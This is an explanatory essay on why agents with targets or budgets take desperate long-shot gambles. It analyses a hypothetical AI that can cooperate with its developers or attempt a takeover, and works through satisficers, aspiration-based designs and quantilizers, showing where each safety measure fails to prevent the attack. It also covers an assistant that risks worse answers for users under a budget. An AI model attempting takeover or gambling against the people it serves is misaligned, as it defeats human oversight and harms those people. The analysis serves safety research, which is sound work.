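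Some researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, use a tie-breaking rule that favours familiar options. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse a method that scores each option as

(share of past trials) × (average reward so far − target)

and chooses the option with the highest score. If an option's average is above the target, having tried it often raises its score, so the system sticks with what it knows. If every option falls short, having tried one often lowers its score, and the system turns to options it has rarely tried.

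Shinriki and colleagues tested the method on rewards of 0 or 1, but the formula also applies to a repeated version of the test gamble. Suppose the learner has tried each option once and the attack failed. If cooperating pays 100 units, its score is 0 and the score for attacking is −50, so the learner cooperates from then on. If cooperating pays 50, both options fall short of the target of 100, cooperating by 50 units and attacking by 100. The scores balance when the learner cooperates in two-thirds of trials and attacks in the other third, and it keeps to that ratio until an attack succeeds, which takes 10,000 attacks on average. The average reward for attacking is then so high that it would take about 10 million attacks without another win to fall back below the target.

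No real AI could rebel thousands of times in a row, so this shows only how the rule treats a shortfall. Shinriki and colleagues found that a learner keeps exploring when its target is unattainable, and that adjusting the target based on experience reduced losses in their simulations. This agrees with Simon's suggestion that people lower targets they can't reach. If the learner's target fell to 50 units before an attack had succeeded, it would go back to cooperating.

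### Ignoring very small chances

Another approach is to make the agent ignore outcomes that are too unlikely. Armstrong proposed this in the post *Anti-Pascaline agent*, named after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should outweigh any finite loss. Armstrong thought large utilities cause trouble only when combined with tiny probabilities, so limiting their combined effect might be better than choosing an arbitrary ceiling for utility.

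The designer picks a small probability, ε. For each policy, the agent finds the utility level that the policy has at most an ε chance of exceeding, and counts anything higher as being at that level. Similarly, it counts very unlikely disasters as only as bad as the worst result that isn't so improbable. It then picks the policy with the highest average adjusted utility.

If ε is 1 in 1,000, the chance that an attack succeeds in the test gamble is too small to count, so attacking is worth 0. The agent cooperates for 100 units, 50 units or any other positive payment. When the alternative is shutdown, both options are worth 0 and the agent is indifferent. This is a considerable improvement on a utility ceiling, which leaves the agent slightly preferring to attack. Here even the smallest drawback to attacking would make shutdown the better option. But if ε were only 1 in 100,000, the prize would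 count in full and the agent would attack in all three versions.

One reader objected that the method distorts the agent's values. If an outcome isn't worth a small sacrifice at low odds, the reader argued, then by the definition of utility the agent's utility function overstates the outcome's value, and the designer should correct the function. Armstrong answered that some people believe in unbounded utility but don't want tiny probabilities to determine their decisions, and that people's values are much less settled in extreme cases than in everyday ones.

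Another reader imagined a self-driving car that ignores any risk below 1 in 10,000. It would keep overtaking dangerously, and after thousands of such manoeuvres it would probably have a terrible accident. Armstrong's design reduces this problem by having the agent choose a policy for its whole future at once, so that repeated small risks add up, but this also adds up repeated small chances of winning. With ε at 1 in 1,000, an agent that expects ten independent chances to attack still ignores the prize, because its chance of winning at least once is just under ε. With 11 chances, that probability is just over ε, so the agent takes the prize into account and plans to attack. The protection therefore fails for an agent that can survive failed attacks and try again.

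Armstrong followed this with "Anti-Pascaline satisficer", posted on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong on 14 April 2015. Combining a utility cap with ignoring unlikely outcomes helps with the obsessive counting that a cap alone can cause. Suppose a capped-utility agent has received its 100 units but thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the payment is fake. It values its position at 99.99, so it could still gain up to 0.01 by taking control of the bank to make sure. If it also ignores unlikely outcomes at both extremes, with the threshold ε set to 1 in 1,000, it values its position at the full 100 and has nothing to gain from more certainty.

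### Aiming for an exact average

An expected-value satisficer accepts the attack because its target sets only a minimum. A commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post suggested adding a maximum, by giving an agent a utility of 1 if its expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. An option with an expected number above 11 would then be unacceptable.

A group led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research has developed this idea into a family of aspiration-based designs. In the simplest, the agent aims to make the expected total of some quantity equal a given number. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends this design to several quantities. The user specifies a set of acceptable expected totals, such as ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most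 one euro each. The agent has to get the expected totals into that set, and it gains nothing by going further.

The design assumes that the agent has a correct model of its environment, including the probability of each result of each action. With a single quantity, the agent works roughly as follows:

1. It selects a candidate action by any method the designer likes.
2. If the expected total from that action is too high, it selects a second action whose expected total is lower, and vice versa.
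3. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that bring the average to the target.
4. It carries out the chosen action, works out what average it now needs from the remaining steps, and repeats the process.

Dima and colleagues prove that this procedure achieves the target whenever some policy can.

In the test gamble, an agent whose expected total must equal 100 units can't simply attack, because an average of 100,000 is far too high. If cooperating pays 100 units, it can cooperate every time. If cooperating pays less, the average has to come from a mixture. Writing *m* for the probability of attacking and *x* for the payment, the agent needs

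100,000*m* + *x*(1 − *m*) = 100.

For a payment of 50 units, *m* is about 1 in 2,000, and for shutdown it is 1 in 1,000. The expected-value satisficer would attack every time in both cases, so aiming for an exact average makes attacks at least a thousand times rarer. But it doesn't rule out attacks, and it requires some if these are the only two options.

The long shot can also be part of an acceptable policy when a fair payment is available. Suppose the agent's goal is an average of 100 units, and it can cooperate for 100 units, attack, or do nothing and receive 0. Attacking with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and otherwise doing nothing averages exactly 100, so it meets the goal as well as cooperating does. An agent that could give resources away could even attack every time, if it planned to keep only 1,000,000 of the billion units after a win. Both of these attacking policies almost always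 leave the agent with nothing.

Heitzig's group recognises that an agent asked to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level could reach the right expected value by randomising between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The group therefore uses an exact target to leave the agent a choice of many policies, and proposes further criteria for choosing among them.

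### Criteria for excluding the long shot

Low variance is the criterion most relevant to a long shot. Variance measures how far results spread around their average. Cooperating for a sure 100 units has a variance of zero, while the mixture of attacking and doing nothing has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 316,000 units. An agent that prefers low variance would therefore strongly favour cooperating. But if cooperating pays only 50 units and there are no other options, every policy that averages 100 includes some chance of attacking, so a preference for low variance can't rule it out.

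Dima and colleagues also propose two safety criteria that don't depend on the quantity in the target. One of them, disordering potential, is the greatest unpredictability the agent could cause from a given position, whether deliberately or through an internal fault. They measure it by Shannon entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of possibilities when all are equally likely. The criterion is meant to keep the agent out of positions where it could throw its surroundings into disorder, which should discourage it from acquiring a great deal of power.

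However, the measure averages over the results of an action, so a long shot may barely raise it. Suppose a successful attack would let the agent bring about any of a million different futures, an entropy of about 13.8, and a failed attack would lead to shutdown. Because the probability of success is only 1 in 10,000, attacking has a disordering potential of about 0.002, including the uncertainty about whether it will work. Cooperating and then choosing between two ordinary tasks has a disordering potential of about 0.69, so the criterion would favour the attack.

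The other safety criterion penalises departures from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks. Its penalty for an action rises with the logarithm of how rare that action is under the default. If people in the agent's position would attack once in a billion times and otherwise cooperate, the penalty is about 21 points higher for attacking than for cooperating. Unlike disordering potential, this criterion doesn't become weaker when the attack is less likely to succeed.

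The designers suggest choosing an action at random, with lower probabilities for actions with higher penalties. They advise against simply choosing the action with the lowest penalty, because that is another form of optimisation and could lead to extreme behaviour if the criteria were flawed. They also think randomness is itself useful, because an action picked at random from many adequate ones is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

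How well this works depends on a parameter, β, that sets how strongly penalties affect the choice. With β at 1, a difference of 21 points makes the agent about a billion times less likely to select attacking than cooperating as its candidate. With β at 0.1, it is only about eight times less likely. Even if the agent selects attacking, it must balance the attack with an action worth less than 100 units to reach the required average of 100, so it will attack with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

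A firmer method is to limit the chance of an attack in the goal itself. Dima and colleagues show that a goal can include an upper limit on the probability of an event. A developer could ask for an average of 100 units and at most a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an attempted takeover. This would rule out the mixture with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking, but someone would have to define a takeover in terms the agent's model can represent.

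The limit also makes some targets impossible to reach. If cooperating yields 50 units and the agent may attack at most once in a million times, its highest possible average is about 50.1 units. It can't reach a target of 100, so the proof that it will meet its target no longer applies. The developer must then raise the reward for cooperating or lower the target. In the shutdown version, any average above 0 requires some chance of an attack, so an agent that must never attack needs a target of 0.

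## Why do agents gamble when they fall short of a need?

In the test gamble, the target-probability agent gives up a sure 50 units for a long shot because 50 is less than its target of 100. Mathematicians have worked out how best to gamble to reach a target, and researchers in other fields have looked for the same behaviour in hungry animals, poor households and failing banks.

### Bold play

Suppose a gambler has $100, owes $200 by morning and can raise money only by betting on red at American roulette. Red covers 18 of the wheel's 38 pockets, so a bet on red has about a 47.4% chance of doubling the stake and otherwise loses it. Each dollar staked loses about 5.3 cents on average, so a maximiser whose utility is linear in money would refuse to play. But $100 won't pay the debt, so this gambler has a reason to bet.

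Staking the whole $100 on one spin succeeds 47.4% of the time. Betting $1 at a time until the money reaches $200 or runs out succeeds only about 0.0027% of the time, or once in about 37,650 attempts. If the gambler starts with enough for *N* bets of equal size, the chance of doubling the money before losing it all is

1 / (1 + (20/18)<sup>*N*</sup>),

where 20/18 is the ratio of losing pockets to winning ones.

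Small bets do badly because the gambler has to make so many of them. A gambler who stakes $1 at a time makes about 1,900 bets on average and loses an average of 5.3 cents on each, which adds up to almost the entire $100. A gambler who makes a single large bet risks the money only once.

In 1965 the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage gave the name "bold play" to the strategy of staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. A gambler with $150 who needs $200 stakes $50 and, if that loses, stakes the remaining $100, which gives a 72.3% chance of success. A gambler with $25 has to win three times in a row, which happens 10.6% of the time. Dubins and Savage proved that if every bet wins less than half the time, no strategy gives a better chance of reaching the target than bold play.

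The proof assumes that the odds stay the same and that the gambler can stake any amount up to the whole fortune. As *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* explains, Dubins later showed that bold play may not be best if the chance of winning depends on how much money the gambler has. When the size of bets is limited and each bet is very unlikely to win, a gambler can also sometimes do better than bold play by first staking slightly less than the limit.

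Good odds reverse the advice. The table compares American roulette with an imaginary wheel that has 20 red pockets out of 38.

| Size of each bet | Chance of turning $100 into $200 with 18 red pockets | Chance with 20 red pockets |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| $10 | 25.9% | 74.1% |
| $1 | 0.0027% | 99.9973% |

On the imaginary wheel, each dollar staked gains 5.3 cents on average. Many small bets let these gains build up, while one large bet leaves the result mostly to luck. If a bet won exactly half the time, the chance of success would be 50% whatever the size of the bets.

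An agent with a target is therefore bold only when it has no reliable way to reach it. In the test gamble, the target-probability agent attacks when cooperating pays 50 units because it would receive that payment only once. If its developers offered 50 units today and another 50 tomorrow, it would cooperate on both days and be certain of reaching its target of 100.

### Beating an uncertain target

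An agent that maximises its probability of reaching a target is also an expected-utility maximiser. Conversely, many expected-utility maximisers act as if they were aiming for a target they are unsure of. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) shows that the expected utility of a lottery can be read as the probability that its result will be at least as good as an independent random benchmark.

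To convert one into the other, take a utility function that rises with resources and has a lower and an upper limit, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. It then has the same form as a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that an uncertain quantity is no greater than a certain value. Call that quantity the target, *T*, and let

*U*(*x*) = P(*T* ≤ *x*).

The utility of 50 units is now the probability that 50 units will be enough. If *X* is the uncertain result of an option, averaging over its possible values gives

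expected utility = Σ P(*X* = *x*) × P(*T* ≤ *x*) = P(*X* ≥ *T*),

which is the probability that the option meets the target.

Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extended this to Savage's axioms, a standard set of conditions for rational choice when the agent must judge the probabilities itself. If an agent obeys the axioms, nobody can tell from its choices whether it is maximising expected utility or its chance of meeting an uncertain target.

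Several agents from earlier sections can be translated in this way:

| Agent | Equivalent target | Chance that 100 units are enough | Chance that 50 units are enough | Chance that an attack gets enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility up to 1 billion units | Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 billion | 0.00001% | 0.000005% | 0.01% |
| CARA with α = 0.01 | Exponentially distributed, with an average of 100 | 63% | 39% | 0.01% |
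| Capped utility | Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 | 100% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Target-probability agent | Exactly 100 | 100% | 0% | 0.01% |

The linear agent attacks because it behaves as if it might need hundreds of millions of units, whereas the CARA agent behaves as if it probably needs fewer than 100. Castagnoli and Li Calzi likewise explain risk aversion as the behaviour of an agent for which low targets are most likely.

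The result in the last row also depends on the target being sharp. Suppose an agent's target follows a bell curve centred on 100 units, with a standard deviation of 20. The 50 units from cooperating then have a 0.6% chance of being enough, far better than the 0.01% chance from attacking, so the agent cooperates. If the standard deviation is only 10, the chance that 50 units will be enough falls to about 0.00003%, and the agent attacks. An agent facing a shortfall gambles at very long odds only if it is nearly sure that the safe option won't be enough.

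The equivalence holds only if the target is independent of the options. In an example from Bordley and LiCalzi, an investor chooses between portfolios whose returns depend on inflation. The same return is worth less when prices are rising quickly, so the investor may need a different target when inflation is high, and no single utility function for returns will then describe the choice. Utility must also be bounded, because a maximiser whose utility rises without limit has no equivalent target.

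### Agents that stop when their budget runs out

An agent can also take desperate gambles without having a target. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied agents that maximise their total reward over a fixed number of rounds. Each agent has a budget that grows with gains and shrinks with losses, and the agent must stop if the budget reaches zero.

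This rule changes the agent's incentives in two ways. An agent with a budget of *b* can't lose more than *b*, so a reward of *R* counts as max(−*b*, *R*). Economists call this limited liability, and it encourages risk, because very large losses cost the agent no more than moderate ones. But an agent that runs out of money also misses every later reward, which encourages caution. The value of being in a given position is the sum of the two parts:

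value = expected reward this round, with losses limited to the budget + expected value of the later rounds, counting only cases in which the agent survives.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with an AI assistant whose budget is a person's satisfaction with the conversation. If satisfaction runs out, the person leaves. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme (deeply detailed) one. A satisfied person adds 10 points, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100.

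| Action | Possible results | Average reward | Average with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

Ordinarily the moderate answer is best, averaging 7 points against 4.5 for the extreme one. But when the assistant has only 10 points left to lose, it loses 10 whether the penalty is 20 or 100. Because the extreme answer fails less often, it now averages 9 points for the assistant, against 8 for the moderate one. The person still suffers the full effect of a terrible answer, so the assistant's interests differ from the person's.

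The number of rounds left is just as important. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a small budget will take risks if it is close enough to the end but, under broad conditions, will play safe if many rounds remain. An agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the highest average reward. In the assistant example, an agent with a low budget stops choosing the risky answer when the horizon is lengthened from 100 rounds to 200.

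The same reasoning applies to a repeated version of the test gamble. Suppose developers pay the linear maximiser 100 units in each of ten rounds, it can attack in any round, and a failed attack ends the payments. Its best plan is to collect nine payments and attack in the tenth round, when a failed attack would lose it only one payment. Regular payments therefore delay this agent's attack only until they are about to end.

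These theorems are about ideal agents that know all the probabilities and manage a single resource. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also ran a small, informal test on five language models. Each model started with $1 and could choose a silver coin that always paid $1 or a gold coin with equal chances of winning and losing $10. Losing everything ended the game. With three rounds to play, choosing gold first gives an expected final wealth of about $6.88, compared with $6.50 for silver, but with ten rounds silver is better.

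Three models that reason at length before answering (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one. When told to answer quickly, they chose silver in the short game too. Two models without this ability chose silver in both games. But the prompt instructed the models to maximise their expected returns, so the test shows that some models could find the best strategy and gives little evidence about whether they would gamble for purposes of their own.

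Since the assistant can't lose more than its budget, counting a very dissatisfied person as −1,000 instead of −100 would not change its choice. Developers can instead get it to choose the safer action by raising the reward for an outcome that only that action can produce. With 10 points left and one round to go, a bonus of more than 8 points for a neutral response would make the assistant ask for more detail. If every available action carries some chance of the outcome the developers want to avoid, no adjustment of the rewards can rule that outcome out.

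### Gambling for resurrection

Limited liability is at its most destructive when a failing firm takes a bad risk because someone else will bear most of the loss. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million but has only $90 million. If it does nothing, the depositors get the $90 million and the owners get nothing. The bank could instead put all its money into a venture with a 10% chance of doubling it and a 90% chance of losing everything. If the venture succeeds, the bank has $180 million and the owners keep $80 million after paying the depositors. The gamble is therefore worth $8 million to the owners on average, so they prefer it to doing nothing. The depositors, or whoever insures them, can expect only $10 million instead of $90 million, so the gamble loses $72 million overall on average.

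The owners of a healthy bank have no such motive. If the bank had $120 million, they would keep $20 million by playing safe. The same venture would give them a 10% chance of $140 million, or $14 million on average, so they would turn it down.

Political scientists apply the same argument to leaders who are losing a war. A leader who will lose office after any defeat may prefer to fight on with a small chance of victory, because soldiers and civilians would suffer most of the harm from a worse defeat. The argument weakens if the leader could still retire safely after a negotiated peace, or could face prison after a catastrophe, because the leader then has something to lose by fighting on.

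Historical cases are weaker evidence than the arithmetic. A reckless loan by a failing bank may be a gamble for resurrection, but over-optimistic or dishonest managers make such loans too. It is even harder to know what a leader thought the odds were when deciding to continue a war.

### Hungry animals

In biology, the need is food. A small bird in winter has to store enough energy during the day to survive the night. In a model that Stephens published in 1981, the bird chooses between food sources with the same average yield but different amounts of variation, and tries to maximise its chance of surviving. If its energy at dusk follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and it needs *R*, its chance of survival is

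1 − Φ((*R* − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve.

Suppose the bird needs 100 kilojoules to survive. If both sources provide 110 on average, the steady one guarantees survival, while one with a standard deviation of 10 gives only an 84% chance. If both provide 90 on average, the bird will certainly die if it chooses the steady source but has a 16% chance of surviving if it chooses the variable one. Under the energy-budget rule, which generalises from this example, animals should avoid variation when they expect to have enough and seek it when they don't.

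The best-known support comes from experiments by Caraco and colleagues on yellow-eyed juncos, which are small North American birds. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) describes one of these experiments, from 1990, in which the birds chose between a feeding station that always gave four millet seeds and another that gave one or seven with equal probability. At 19°C they preferred the constant station. At 1°C, when they needed more energy to survive, they preferred the variable one.

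This pattern has not held up well across species. Kacelnik and Bateson compiled 59 studies of 28 species and found that when the amount of food varied, animals mostly avoided risk and were sometimes indifferent to it. The animals' energy budgets affected their preferences in only some of the studies. In 2013, more than three decades after Caraco's first experiment, Kacelnik and El Mouden concluded that most studies hadn't found the predicted switch, even though journals probably favour positive results, and that failures to find it had become more common over time. They also objected that the original models unrealistically assumed that animals know the probabilities.

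Perception might explain much of the caution. Animals tend to judge amounts by their ratios, so the step from one seed to five seems larger than the step from five to nine. In *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues, 2021), 58 of 64 ants chose a feeder with a steady, medium-strength sugar solution over one that alternated between weak and strong solutions of the same average strength. Three-quarters still chose the steady feeder when the variable one was considerably sweeter on average. They had no clear preference when the two feeders had the same geometric mean, the average that an animal judging by ratios would compare.

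These ants had gone without food for four days, but they are a poor test of the energy-budget rule because a colony pools what its workers bring home. Judging by ratios also can't explain why a cold junco would come to prefer the variable option. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats spent less time in risky patches when the journey between patches was short. When a longer journey made conditions leaner, they became indifferent to risk but did not come to prefer it as the juncos did.

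Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, defend a weaker form of the rule. They point out that choosing the right option matters only when the animal is close to the threshold. A bird one standard deviation short of what it needs gains a 16% chance of survival by gambling, but a bird 3.7 standard deviations short gains only about 0.01%. Natural selection would barely favour gambling in the second case, so indifference there wouldn't count against the rule. They add that the rule tends to fail in larger species, which can survive a bad day.

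This defence is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to refute unless an experimenter knows how close each animal is to starvation. The defence also matters for the test gamble, because an attack has only a 0.01% chance of success. Even if the rule is right about juncos choosing between one seed and seven, it gives little reason to expect that animals evolved to take gambles at such long odds.

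### People below the threshold

Some studies of poverty have long found that poor people avoid risk because they can't afford a loss, while others have found that they take risks because they have little to lose. The desperation threshold model, which de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026) set out in *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking*, allows for both findings.

The model starts from basic needs that people can't meet bit by bit. A landlord can evict a tenant who pays 90% of the rent, so the last 10% is worth far more than the rest. Utility therefore rises slowly when resources are very low, steeply around the threshold, and slowly again above it. People just above the threshold should be especially cautious, and people below it should take risks they would otherwise refuse. An agent with an uncertain target would have the same S-shaped curve if the target most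 likely lay near the threshold, so people who follow the model can be expected-utility maximisers.

Laboratory experiments consistently support the model. *The desperation threshold* (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reviews nine of them. In a typical one, participants earn points by choosing between a steady option and a variable one, and are paid only if they reach a minimum. They usually choose the steady option when it will earn them enough points and switch to the variable one when it won't. In one set of experiments, participants could also steal points from each other at the risk of a fine, and they stole more when they were below the minimum.

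Mishra and colleagues separated the effect of need from an effect described by prospect theory, in which people take more risks when a choice is presented in terms of losses. Both affected people's choices, but need had a considerably larger effect.

Several of these experiments had ten or fewer participants, and in all of them the researchers told participants the exact threshold. They show that people can adjust their risk-taking to a target when the rules are clear. Du Buisson de Courson also warns that the review was informal and may have favoured studies that fit the model.

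*Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025) uses monthly surveys of 232 adults in France and 240 in the UK over a year. Participants made seven hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a sure sum, which rose from €100 to €700. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would take the bet over any sum below €400. On average, participants chose the bet in 2.3 of the seven choices.

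The researchers measured resources objectively by comparing household income with unavoidable costs such as rent and energy. They also measured resources subjectively by asking people how likely they thought they were to become destitute or to lose a suitable home or job.

| Group of responses | Took more than four of the bets | Took none |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 6% | 17.4% |
| Lowest 5% by objective resources | 8.4% | 34.7% |
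| Lowest 5% by subjective resources | 12% | 23.7% |

Someone who takes more than four bets prefers a gamble to a sure sum larger than its average payoff. Responses from people who felt poorest were twice as likely as the average response to show this recklessness. They were also more likely to show extreme caution, and caution remained about twice as common as recklessness. On the objective measure, the increase in risk taking was too small to be statistically significant.

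The predicted V-shape was also clearer for people's own view of their situation than for the objective measure. De Courson and colleagues fitted a model made of two straight lines and found that risk taking fell as subjective resources fell, then rose steeply below a turning point. Only 3.9% of responses were below that point, and a smooth curve didn't fit significantly better than a single straight line. The objective measure showed no significant rise in risk taking at the lowest levels of resources.

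This is moderate evidence that a small group of desperate risk-takers exists among a larger group of cautious people. The sample did not represent either country, the bets were hypothetical, and the survey can't establish what caused what. For example, someone in a panic might both report a worse financial situation and prefer riskier bets. But the researchers found no sign that people with fewer resources had understood the questions less well, since their answers to the risk questions were no less consistent than other people's.

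Studies of real decisions support this. Kunreuther and Wright examined farmers in twentieth-century Bangladesh and the nineteenth-century US South, who could grow food or a riskier crop for sale. Medium-sized farms devoted a smaller share of their land to the risky crop than large farms did, but the smallest farms also devoted a large share to it. After an unexpected flood in Australia, homeowners who had lost property took more risks in a gambling task than neighbours whose houses had stayed dry.

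Other results are less clear. One study found that Americans and Japanese people who relied on a monthly payment were more willing to take risks just before it arrived, but another found no difference among Americans with fairly low incomes. Disasters have sometimes made people more cautious. The model is consistent with people becoming either more or less cautious after a disaster, because the loss could push one person below the threshold and leave another just above it. Du Buisson de Courson acknowledges that this makes some of the evidence hard to interpret, but notes that the model would be wrong if, for instance, people with middling resources took the most risks.

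Nearly all of this research uses gambles with a fair chance of success. US state lotteries are closer to true long shots, returning about 70 cents per dollar spent, mostly through rare, large prizes. In states with lotteries, adults in the poorest 1% of postal areas spend an average of $600 a year on tickets, compared with $150 in the richest 1%. Desperation could explain this, but so could a tendency to overweight small probabilities, which requires no unmet need.

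### Punishment and payment

If people below the threshold have little left to lose, harsher punishment should do little to deter them. This parallels the result about penalties for the AI assistant. In de Courson and Nettle's 2021 model, only people in desperate need steal, and increasing the punishment beyond a minimal level doesn't reduce theft. Sometimes it increases theft, because a severe punishment pushes people who were only temporarily desperate further below the threshold.

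Real crime partly fits this prediction. According to Du Buisson de Courson, studies find little evidence that harsher sentences reduce crime, but clear evidence that a higher chance of punishment does. The second finding suggests that many offenders have something to lose or another way to get what they need. A person with no alternative would take any chance of success, however small, as in the shutdown version of the test gamble.

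Helping people stay above the threshold should work better, provided that the help is enough to meet the need. Rudolph and Starke reviewed 41 cross-national studies in 2020, and 32 of them linked more generous welfare to lower crime. Such comparisons can't rule out other differences between countries as the cause. An experiment in Manitoba, Canada, provides more direct evidence. It guaranteed people a basic income, and property and violent crime fell.

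## Does a quantilizer refuse the gamble?

Most of the agents described so far attack when cooperating gets them nothing. A quantilizer rarely would, because its design limits how far it can depart from a set of ordinary actions. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, gives the example of a maximiser that is told to win money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Taylor wanted an agent that would pursue such a goal well without using bizarre and extreme methods.

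### Drawing from the best ordinary actions

A quantilizer needs an estimate of each action's expected utility, a fraction *q* between 0 and 1, and a base distribution. The base distribution might be the actions a human could take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The agent then works as follows:

1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. Starting from the top, it adds up their base probabilities until the total reaches *q*.
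3. It discards everything below that point.
4. It picks at random from what is left, in proportion to the base probabilities.

Suppose the base distribution describes human traders, and *q* is 0.1.

| Action, from highest expected profit to lowest | Share of the base distribution | Chance that a 0.1-quantilizer picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer a market crash and profit from it | 0.1% | 1% |
| Buy shares after careful research | 4.9% | 49% |
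| Buy an index fund | 45% | 50% |
| Trade on rumours | 50% | 0% |

The top 10% of this behaviour includes all the crashes, all the careful research and a ninth of the index fund purchases. The quantilizer makes more money on average than the traders, but is also ten times as likely to crash the market.

When *q* is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, it comes closer to always taking the best action in that distribution.

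### The test gamble

Write *D*(*a*) for the probability of an action in the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) for its probability under the quantilizer. An action that falls entirely within the top fraction has its probability divided by *q*. An action on the boundary gets less than that, and an action below it gets nothing. So for every action,

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*.

A 0.01-quantilizer can therefore make an action at most 100 times as likely as it was.

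Suppose the base distribution assigns a probability of one in a million to attacking and the rest to cooperating. With *q* at 0.01, the quantilizer attacks with a probability of at most one in 10,000, while the linear maximiser would attack every time.

The size of the prize affects only how the quantilizer ranks its actions. Once attacking ranks first, a prize a thousand times larger changes nothing, so the bound limits gambles driven by a large payoff. It also limits gambles driven by having nothing to lose, because lowering the payment for cooperating can't raise attacking above first place.

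However, the quantilizer reaches that bound here. If utility is linear in resources, attacking has the highest expected utility in all three versions, so its probability increases by the full factor of one hundred. Ranking actions by expected utility puts long shots with enormous prizes above almost everything else people do.

A designer can reduce the problem by giving the quantilizer a utility ceiling. If its utility stops rising at 100 units, cooperating for 100 or 50 units ranks above attacking. Cooperation makes up nearly all of the base distribution, so it fills the top 1%, and the agent never attacks. In the shutdown version, attacking ranks first again, and the agent attacks once in 10,000 decisions.

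### A bound on hidden costs

Taylor's main guarantee concerns costs that the utility function leaves out, such as the harm from a market crash. Let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of an action, and suppose that it is never negative. Then

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*D*(*a*) / *q*) *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of ordinary behaviour.

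Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. A rule that made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as in the base distribution would break the guarantee if all the hidden cost lay in that action. A rule that keeps the guarantee can therefore give each action a probability of at most *D*(*a*)/*q*, and it does best by giving that much to the top actions until the probabilities add up to 1, as a quantilizer does.

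The bound can fail if some costs are negative. Suppose that 1% of ordinary actions each do 100 units of hidden harm, while the rest each do one unit of hidden good. The average hidden cost is 0.01 units. If the harmful actions rank highest, a 0.01-quantilizer always picks one of them, at a cost of 100 units. That is 10,000 times the average, while the bound allows at most 100 times.

This could easily happen if small actions have large, unpredictable long-run effects. Harms and benefits might nearly cancel out in ordinary behaviour, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits. MIRI's announcement acknowledges that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

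### Ten thousand decisions

An attack once in 10,000 decisions is rare only if the agent makes few decisions. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

For the base distribution it is about 1%.

| *q* | Chance of attacking in one decision | Chance of at least one attack in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
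| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% |
| 0.000001 | Certain | Certain |

The 0.01-quantilizer's risk over 10,000 decisions would fall to 1% only if attacks made up about one in 100 million decisions drawn from the base distribution.

Most of these attacks would fail. If developers shut the agent down after its first attempt, its chance of succeeding within the 10,000 decisions is only about 1 in 16,000. But developers may run a great many copies of a system. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a language model can seem safe in a small trial and still do something dangerous once it handles billions of requests. They developed a way to forecast such behaviour, including power-seeking actions, for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. If separate copies of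 the 0.01-quantilizer made a billion decisions, they would attack about 100,000 times and succeed about ten times. Copies that imitated the base distribution would attack about 1,000 times and would probably never succeed.

Choosing a whole plan at once doesn't help if *q* stays the same. Under the base distribution, about 1% of plans for 10,000 decisions would contain an attack, and a linear agent ranks all of these above the rest. A 0.01-quantilizer samples from the top 1% of plans, so it almost always picks one with an attack.

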